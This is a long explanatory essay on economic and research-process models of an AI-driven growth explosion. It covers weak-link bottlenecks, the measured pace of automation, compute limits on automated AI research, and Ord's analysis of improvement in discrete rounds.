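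The third column covers all work that someone could do remotely with a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume that this is half of all labour, and labour earns about two thirds of GDP. The gain of 19% at σ = 0.3 looks small for infinite productivity in all of this work, partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into manual work, doubling its workforce, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%.

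Weak links also affect prices. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The Baumol effect, or cost disease, is the general tendency for activities whose productivity rises slowly to take up a growing share of spending, and for the growth of the whole economy to move towards theirs.

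Computers are the clearest recent case. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. The use of computers grew, but their price fell even faster.

Long-run growth has been just as unspectacular. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, which notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at that rate. This record is good evidence about technologies that automate some tasks and leave the rest to people, but much weaker evidence about a technology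 that might eventually do every task.

In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones put the Baumol effect into a growth model with AI and found that a few remaining human tasks could hold growth back even when machines did nearly everything else. But growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. They took the pace of automation as given, so their model could not predict which outcome would occur.

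### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti set out to measure that pace. They used official American data for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and for farming and four industries over somewhat different periods. Their starting point was total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that more workers and more machines cannot account for. In the private business sector, it grew by 1.2% a year. They split this growth in two:

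TFP growth = (people getting better at tasks + other sources) + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

Automation has no term of its own because firms hand a task to a machine once it becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have.

To fill in the equation, the economists had to know which tasks machines took over. They assumed that, on average, those tasks used at least as much labour as the typical task that people still did. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. The assumption is reasonable and testable, but it gives limits on the quantities in the equation rather than exact values.

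They also needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which no official statistics record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. For each task, the tool then estimated how much of the work machines did in successive decades. On average across the private business sector, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

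As automation proceeds at this rate, x, people crowd into fewer tasks. Each remaining task gets more workers, which adds x/(1−σ) to the growth of labour productivity, or about 2.4% a year with x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3. The corresponding measure of productivity grew by 2.3% a year. All other sources of growth, including people getting better at their tasks, therefore contributed at most −0.1% a year in total, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti find this believable. They ask how much better today's graduates are at writing essays or inverting matrices, without a computer, than graduates were in 1950.

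They then imagined that machines had kept improving at their historical rate but that firms had given them no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. By 2023, capital's share of income would have been almost zero instead of the actual 42%, because machines would have kept improving only at tasks that were already cheap. In the four industries, where the data start in 1987, the share of TFP growth lost ranges from 20% in computer manufacturing to 57% in motor vehicles.

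The 87% figure is sensitive to the model's inputs. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1, and it depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over new tasks at only half the estimated rate, the guaranteed gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The provable loss of growth from freezing the tasks would then be a few percent at most. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti described the use of ChatGPT as the key "weak link" in their results. That draft attributed essentially all growth since 1950 to new automation, and the 87% figure comes from the March version.

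### Two simulations of the next decades

The second half of the paper models a loop in which new ideas make machines more productive, firms hand over more tasks to them, output rises, and a fixed share of output pays for further research. The economists call this loop a flywheel. They ran it with three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

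One set of simulations continues the history of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2% in 2020 to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than with steady growth. The three assumptions about the distant future make no visible difference for about 75 years.

The other set applies the record of computer manufacturing to the whole economy. In that industry, machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Simulated growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The real economy has not kept up even the initial 4.2% growth, so the result is better read as an explosion about forty years after the whole economy starts improving and automating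 as fast as the computer industry did.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, gave somewhat faster results, including growth of 13% by 2040 in the computer-industry case. Jones concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly". This is slow only in relative terms, since an economy that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years.

Whether growth explodes in this model depends on a number that works much like r in the software loop. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. They give a useful approximation:

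Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + x/(1−σ)) / (initial growth of total output)

With 0.5% for people, x = 1.7%, σ = 0.3 and initial growth of 3%, Φ is just under 1. With x = 4%, it is about 2. The full calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for the private business sector, which means that growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year instead of exploding.

In the approximation, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.75% would bring Φ up to 1, and the rate can't be measured that precisely by asking ChatGPT. In the January draft, Φ was above 1, so the same history led to an eventual explosion, yet income in 2060 was still only 19% above trend, compared with 13% when Φ was below 1. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether growth would ever explode. Its projections for the next few decades vary much less, provided automation continues at anything like its past pace.

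### When research runs ahead of the economy

The 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues first models research fields that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more AI workers. Growth explodes if the combined feedback is strong enough that each doubling of AI research effort leads to more than one further doubling. The condition r > 1 for software is the special case with only one field.

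A little automation outside software can matter, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose AI does all software research and r for software is 0.95, so progress in software alone would gradually slow. Suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, where each doubling of total effort brings five doublings of chip performance. If AI's 5% of the tasks has a weight of 5%, chip research adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The total is 1.2, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. The paper's simulation, which reached a singularity within six years, also assumed only 5% automation outside software research.

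In the example, AI's 5% of chip research keeps its weight however plentiful AI becomes, which is true only if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, those tasks fall in price and stop mattering, like the two hours of software in the 100-hour job. The contribution from chips then fades, the total falls back towards 0.95, and the acceleration ends. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that such bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough.

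The task formula shows what "fast enough" means. Suppose a fixed number of people still do a small share of the tasks in a field. For AI to keep its weight, the share of tasks that people do must fall by 38% each time the AI workforce doubles if σ = 0.3, or by 29% if σ = 0.5. If the AI workforce doubles every year, these are annual rates. The starting rates in Jones and Tonetti are 1.7% and about 4%. Most of the gap between a singularity within six years and one in 2060 or later comes from the assumption about how fast the last human tasks disappear.

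The two papers also treat research differently. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy produces ideas from ordinary output, so a single process automates research and all other work together. A shortage of kindergarten teachers then slows the invention of better chips as much as the rest of the economy. This keeps the model simple, but it rules out a takeoff that begins inside AI companies while people still do most other work. The model used by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues allows such a takeoff. A critic of their result has to show that people remain essential to research itself, not just somewhere in the economy.

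### How fast the last tasks might go

Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 US government competition. In the abstract of the working paper version of the journal article, Jones adds that people must still decide which problem a computer should solve.

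A direct challenge came in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Jones. Bayesian Investor accepts the structure of the model but expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade. With them, AI would outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of the listed tasks growth needs, and growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% requires an automation rate of about 21% a year, which would halve the remaining human tasks roughly every three years. That automation rate is about twelve times the historical rate and five times the rate in computer manufacturing.

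The blogger's best argument is that the data series in Jones and Tonetti end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about AI systems that can learn many kinds of tasks. If such systems have changed the trend, these data could not show it. The argument for a much faster rate is weaker. Bayesian Investor cites METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks and asserts that the pattern carries over to physical work. But success at long software tasks is only indirect evidence about wiring a house, and two promising papers on robot dexterity do not establish when robots will be cheap and reliable enough to replace electricians.

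Bayesian Investor also blames the model's slow growth almost entirely on the low value of σ (0.2 in a later draft), but the growth formula suggests that the speed of automation matters much more within the range of σ that economists usually find. With an automation rate of 2%, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the contribution to growth from 2.5% to 4% a year. Keeping σ at 0.2 and raising the automation rate to 20% increases it from 2.5% to 25%. σ does matter a great deal for how high output can go if automation stops before it covers every task.

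Physical work might be automated much later than cognitive work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which matching an hour of physical labour takes ten million times as much computation as matching an hour of cognitive labour. If available computation grows by 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after about 11 years and all the physical work only after 92. These parameters are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If computation doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23, and more efficient robot software would shorten it further.

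Growth could also explode even if the last tasks are automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI systems that learn from data, which the economy generates as people and machines carry out tasks. With a fixed stock of machines, the human share of tasks eventually declines as a power law over time. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/time, falling from 10% to 5% takes as long as the entire decline to 10%. Automation slows because machines do the remaining tasks inefficiently and people remain cheaper.

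The result changes once the economy can reinvest its output in more machines. Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth then explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strongly complementary and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. As machines become more plentiful relative to people, it becomes profitable to use them even for tasks they do poorly. An explosion is therefore possible even if many tasks are expensive to automate. The proof assumes that machines can do every task at some price, so it does not apply if there is a task they cannot do at all.

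### How easily tasks can replace one another

Evidence on σ is better than evidence on the future speed of automation, but it is indirect. Economists have mostly measured how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that favours a value of 0.3, and two recent papers that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that σ, which measures substitution between tasks, must be lower than these estimates. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that machines already do and also assign them new tasks. The estimates for machines and workers include both responses, while σ excludes the reassignment of tasks.

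The falling income share of computers points the same way, and it is useful because it covers an enormous drop in price. Most other estimates come from much smaller changes. They say little about an economy in which some tasks cost almost nothing and firms have had decades to redesign their products around the scarce ones. A builder might, for example, switch to prefabricated walls that need no wiring on site. Over a long period, σ could therefore be higher than the estimates suggest, which would leave Davidson's value of two thirds possible but at the high end of the evidence. (How well computing power can replace researchers inside an AI company is a separate quantity, with its own evidence.)

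### Which human tasks can limit growth

People could keep some tasks indefinitely without limiting growth. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes these tasks from bottlenecks in a 2025 paper on work after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any human task given enough computation. In Bara's restatement, a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may continue to do other work, but labour's share of income approaches zero.

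The tasks listed by Jones and Tonetti differ in whether they could hold back the production of more machines. Wiring could, because factories and data centres need electricians, but professional football could not. Dementia care and kindergartens are harder to classify. Robots and chips can multiply without them, but families would not accept more gadgets in exchange for worse care of their parents. If people regard care as essential, the Baumol effect applies, and a growing share of spending goes to carers while measured growth slows. AI research and machine production could therefore accelerate sharply while GDP, which also counts care, rises much less. Bayesian Investor similarly expects the weak links after 2030 to be things like energy, with human labour mostly irrelevant to them.

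If some essential tasks can never be automated, output cannot reach a singularity. In the simulations where people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. Income could still rise a great deal before reaching its limit. With people doing 19% of tasks in 2023, the figures in Jones and Tonetti imply that income per person could rise about 18-fold, even if people never got better at their work. At σ = 0.5, the limit would be nearly 70-fold. The economy could therefore grow extremely fast for years, and for much of that time models with and without permanent human tasks would show similar growth.

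If machines can eventually do every bottleneck task, weak links mainly affect when explosive growth begins. But a constant automation rate produces only steady growth. For growth to be explosive, the rate must keep rising or the last task must be automated within a finite time. The dangers of AI may arrive sooner than the benefits. Jones warns that weak links can speed up the risks, because someone who wants to do harm, for instance by hacking the financial system, needs to damage only one link.

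Researchers can measure the automation rate before growth changes, unlike many other proposed mechanisms. If machines began taking on 10% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share would fall from 19% to about 11% within five years. Careful surveys of what workers in each industry do could detect a change of that size, and would be a better source than an AI tool's reconstruction of the past.

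## Computing power as a limit on automated AI research

A shortage of chips could hold back AI research even after AI systems have taken over every task that human researchers do. Researchers can't tell from theory alone which ideas will improve an AI model, so they have to run experiments, which use compute. Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers within months, but adding chips requires factories and power. Extra thinking may also be a poor substitute for experiments. If all this is right, a company with millions of automated researchers would have most of them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

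The basic model of the software loop leaves out this problem because it includes only the chips that run AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for testing ideas (experimental compute), running the AI workers (inference compute), and producing the next model (training compute). A shortage of any of these could weaken the loop. All three draw on the same chips, so a company that runs more AI workers has fewer chips left for the experiments those workers propose. Some recent models still include only inference compute, and Tadepalli (2026) acknowledges in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that his is one of them.

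### The speed limit

Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour (human or artificial) and F the pace of software progress, with all three starting at 1. The formula that combined tasks can also combine these two inputs:

F = [ ½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

As before, σ = 1/(1−ρ), but here it measures how easily labour can replace compute within AI research. If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, F cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however many researchers there are. The table shows how many times faster software would improve with more labour and the same number of chips.

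| Research labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the starting level | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI made this form of the objection, citing a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 between labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that value limits the speed-up to about sixfold. Other economic estimates imply limits between about twofold and 100-fold.

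A sixfold speed-up would not last, because ideas also get harder to find. Suppose β is 0.5. Once extra labour adds nothing more, each doubling of software efficiency slows progress by 29%. At σ = 0.71, progress would return to its original pace after five doublings, even with unlimited labour. Software would then be 32 times as efficient as at the start. At σ = 0.83, it would take ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold. Progress could still be much faster in the meantime. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months with human researchers, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, unlimited AI labour at σ = 0.71 would complete five doublings in about nine months, while a fixed human workforce would need more than four years.

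In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when software progress alone can cause an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar λ > β. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

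### Evidence from four AI companies

Factories are a weak guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They inferred σ from how companies respond to changes in the price of researchers relative to compute. If that relative price doubles and companies use twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1, and a larger response means a higher σ.

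With total research compute as the input, the estimated σ was 2.58, meaning that each doubling of wages relative to the price of compute went with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. At that value, labour and compute would be close substitutes, and the speed limit would disappear.

They then replaced total compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could afford, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers don't help without extra frontier experiments.

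Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that it was replacing labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment of a given size relative to the frontier rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably cannot do without it.

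Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changes σ drastically, which should not happen if total compute is the right measure. However, the frontier version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation and accounts for nearly all the variation, leaving little for prices to explain. Such data could easily produce a σ near zero even if labour could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

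The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, on top of the falling price of chips, and adjusting for this effect of algorithms lowers σ to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call the adjusted results qualitatively similar, but the adjustment moves σ from above 1 to below it. With equal weights, the maximum speed-up within one standard error of 0.89 ranges from about 14-fold to practically unlimited, so the company data rule out very little.

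### Whether experiments have to keep growing

Tom Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first argues that most estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms have had time to adapt, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. The narrow range of the data is a good reason to distrust the speed limits, which could be too high or too low. To reorganise quickly, AI systems would also have to discover methods that need less compute without running many experiments.

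Davidson also finds the speed limits implausibly low, arguing that unlimited superhuman researchers could surely speed up progress at least tenfold, and probably thirtyfold, by running smaller tests, stopping failures early and improving every piece of software. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best one instead of its typical one. That improvement would exceed the limit of 5.7 at σ = 0.71, even without additional staff. However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

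Past growth in compute provides a better test of σ. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so at σ = 0.71 unlimited compute with a fixed staff could also speed up progress only 5.7-fold. Compute for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude since 2012, far more than research labour, and companies still want more. This is strong evidence against a low σ between labour and total compute. It is much weaker evidence against a low σ between labour and frontier experiments, because training runs also got larger and the number of frontier experiments changed far less.

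Davidson also replies that more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments on models of a given ability. With this change to the equations, both inputs to F grow in proportion to A, so F does too, whatever the value of σ. An explosion then requires only that λ exceed β, as in the basic software loop.

This reply works only if small experiments remain useful. Developers usually spend efficiency gains on more capable models, so a test that uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run needs as many chips as before. A developer could stop enlarging its models for a while and run more experiments instead, but it would learn mostly about models of the current size.

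Davidson responds that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near that scale, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. But the number of these experiments that the leading companies could run matters most. A company that spent a hundred times more on its largest model could also have spent a hundred times more on experiments, and so run as many near that scale as before.

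In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson writes that a crux of the debate is whether improvements to small models transfer to large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. From the limited data available, they conclude that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say nobody yet knows whether experiments need to grow that way.

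Choosing experiments better would help in either case. A team that runs fewer useless tests can run more useful ones on the same chips, although this gain is limited once few useless tests remain. AI systems do little of this choosing so far. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents write, and that people still judge which ideas to pursue.

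Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and Davidson thinks where it falls in this range matters little in the early stages. That is true for a tenfold increase in labour, but for a 1,000-fold increase the speed-up in the table ranges from 10 at σ = 0.83 to 32 at σ = 1. Davidson also estimates a 10–40% chance that developers could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

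### How AI companies divide their chips

AI developers spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The shares for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of actual computation.

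The figures also cast doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but it appears to have changed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI could therefore run more experiments relative to the size of its flagship model.

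The claim that AI labour can outgrow the supply of chips fits the data from 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading companies are expanding faster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. These companies can grow faster than the world's supply for a while because they started with a modest share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

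The use of AI workers is growing much faster still. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median was $2,400 in OpenAI's November update and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Emberson estimates the growth rate given in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

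The use of agent time cannot keep doubling every month for long without more efficient software. At $2,400 each per working day, a thousand researchers use about $600 million of agent time a year, a little over 1% of a $50 billion compute budget. Six more doublings would bring that to almost $40 billion. List prices overstate what the chips cost OpenAI, but the lower actual cost would allow only a few more doublings. After that, running more AI workers would mean taking chips away from experiments, training or paying customers.

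It is harder to tell whether agents are already getting more out of each chip. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown significantly. The company describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

OpenAI's experience that August suggests that researchers do have experiments waiting for chips. On 7 August, the company placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI did not report how valuable the other work was.

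### How a chip shortage would change a takeoff

This mechanism is easy to add to the equations. Davidson's 2023 simulation already treated experimental compute as an input to software research, and Forethought's later analysis of the software loop included it with σ set to 1. Researchers disagree about the value of σ and how large an experiment must be to be useful.

If useful experiments must grow with the largest models and σ is well below 1, software alone cannot cause an explosion. Progress could speed up sharply for a while, but research effort would then grow only as fast as the supply of experiments. Steady growth in chips would produce steady exponential progress at best, and anything faster would require AI to speed up chip production too. If small experiments remain informative as models improve, an explosion is still possible whenever r exceeds 1, and a shortage of chips would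 mainly affect how soon it comes and how fast it goes. (Even with plenty of chips, an experiment takes time to run, which is a separate limit.)

AI companies could measure much of this themselves. They could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress, or check how often improvements found on small models still work at full scale. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to estimate σ. OpenAI's August restrictions came close to a natural experiment, but the company published only where the chips went. A useful estimate would also need data on how much the research slowed.

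## Research steps that cannot be hurried by adding researchers

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its experiments to finish. Training a leading AI model takes months, and nobody can use the new model until the run ends. Most takeoff equations leave out this wait. In them, software improves smoothly, and every small gain speeds up research immediately.

Two researchers published objections to this in the summer of 2026. Ord worked out what happens when AI improves in rounds that each take time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) asked how many researchers can usefully work at once.

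### Improvement in rounds

When a microphone picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker, the sound gets louder each time it goes around. Ord points out that the volume rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to describe the result well enough. The loops through which AI improves AI can take much longer. Rewriting the tools and prompts around a model may take seconds, but designing a better pretraining process (the first stage of training) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

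Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, T. If A_n is the level of technology after n rounds and f(A) is the gain from one round, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With f(A) = A² and technology starting at 1, the smooth version, dA/dt = A², makes technology infinite after one year. If each round of research takes a year, technology reaches only 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but every value is finite.

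Whatever f is, the total is finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter, as long as each takes at least some minimum time.

### How quickly the rounds must shorten

A singularity remains possible if the rounds shorten without limit. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

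- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite number
- the gains in A add up to infinity

Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can cross infinitely many ever-shorter distances.

Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years, so the rounds last a year, six months, four months and so on. Progress accelerates dramatically, but the total time has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. After 20 years, AI has completed about 270 million rounds, and each new one lasts about a tenth of a second.

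Now suppose the nth round takes 1/2^n years, so the rounds last six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Each round takes half of the time left in the year, so infinitely many rounds fit into one year. A then becomes infinite at the end of the year even if every round adds the same small amount. But the rounds would have to become absurdly short, with the twentieth lasting 30 seconds.

Larger gains per round cannot produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds shorten as 1/n and each multiplies A by 2^A, so A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite in finite time. In another, the rounds shorten as 1/n^1.01 and the nth adds only 1/n to A, yet A becomes infinite after about a century if the first round takes a year. Even after a thousand rounds, the round lengths in the two examples differ by only 7%, so no realistic measurement could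 show which process was under way.

Ord traces the idea of ever-shorter rounds to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the research behind this. The first doubling takes two years and makes the AI researchers twice as fast. The next takes one year, the one after that six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

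*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) reached a similar result with a different model, in which each equal addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. Human researchers add knowledge at a steady rate, so computer speed grows exponentially. If computers do the research, they add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and speed becomes infinite at a finite date. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) reduced this to one equation, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), in which x becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, and an exponent of 1.1 delays it to time 10.

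Moravec also worked out how much faster each generation of machines must be to produce a singularity. There is no singularity if the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, but if it is n² times as fast and the first round takes a year, all the rounds together take about 20 months. These models can therefore produce a singularity even when progress comes in rounds. But as Ord notes, faster chips have required ever more labour and capital, and there are practical limits to how quickly engineers can bring a new generation into production.

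### Explosive growth without a singularity

Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, a strong feedback loop would normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

Smooth equations rarely give this result, because modellers usually make the speed of progress proportional to a power of A. Any power above 1 then leads to a singularity, which is why Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats r > 1 as the exact condition for one. Ord offers a counterexample:

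dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising, but too slowly for A to become infinite in finite time. Starting from 10, A reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

Such an equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it to a power of A because it avoids infinity. Ord admits that a little duplicated work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would be enough to change the result. The equation would be little more than a curiosity if fixed rounds did not produce the same kind of growth so easily:

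| Gain, f(A) | Smooth growth | Rounds of fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | exponential |
| A log A | double exponential | faster than exponential |
| A² | infinite at a finite date | double exponential |
| e^A | infinite at a finite date | a tower of exponentials, one level taller each round |

Rising growth rates are poor evidence of an approaching singularity. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, growth would keep accelerating, but capability would never become infinite in finite time. Similarly, an r above 1 over a few years is some evidence for an explosion, but whether a singularity follows depends on the whole future path.

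Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. Generation time is how long a round takes, while doubling time also depends on how much A grows in that round. A one-second round that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. Suppose every round takes six months and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks and would approach zero if the pattern continued, but the fixed generation time still rules out a singularity.

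A measure can also become infinite because of how it is defined. An AI system that gets 99% of tasks right makes one mistake per 100 tasks on average. At 99.9% it makes one per 1,000, and at 100% the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. Ord warns that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite once AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if that AI lacked other abilities.

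### When rounds stop getting shorter

A minimum generation time might not slow progress for years. Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes six months, and each later one is 20% shorter. Infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, progress is the same until about month 25, when AI has completed eight rounds. By month 30 it has completed thirteen, and A is about 8,000 times its starting level. After that, A doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until something else slows it down.

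Ord thinks an explosion might go through similar phases. Human researchers would first produce exponential progress. AI would then shorten the rounds, and growth would accelerate until the rounds reached their minimum length. After that, progress would continue at a much faster exponential rate before levelling off near some limit on capability.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines one cause of long research rounds, the time it takes to train a new model. Training a leading model took about three months when the paper was written. Under Davidson's median assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before software research becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers also have to halve the training time. They can do this by using one more doubling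 of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. The cycle therefore needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

This estimate assumes that developers have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. Davidson's simple spreadsheet model instead starts with a long training run at the moment AI takes over all the research, and the delay is much greater:

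| Software doublings before research becomes twice as fast | Months to singularity without retraining | With a first training run of 30 days | With a first training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
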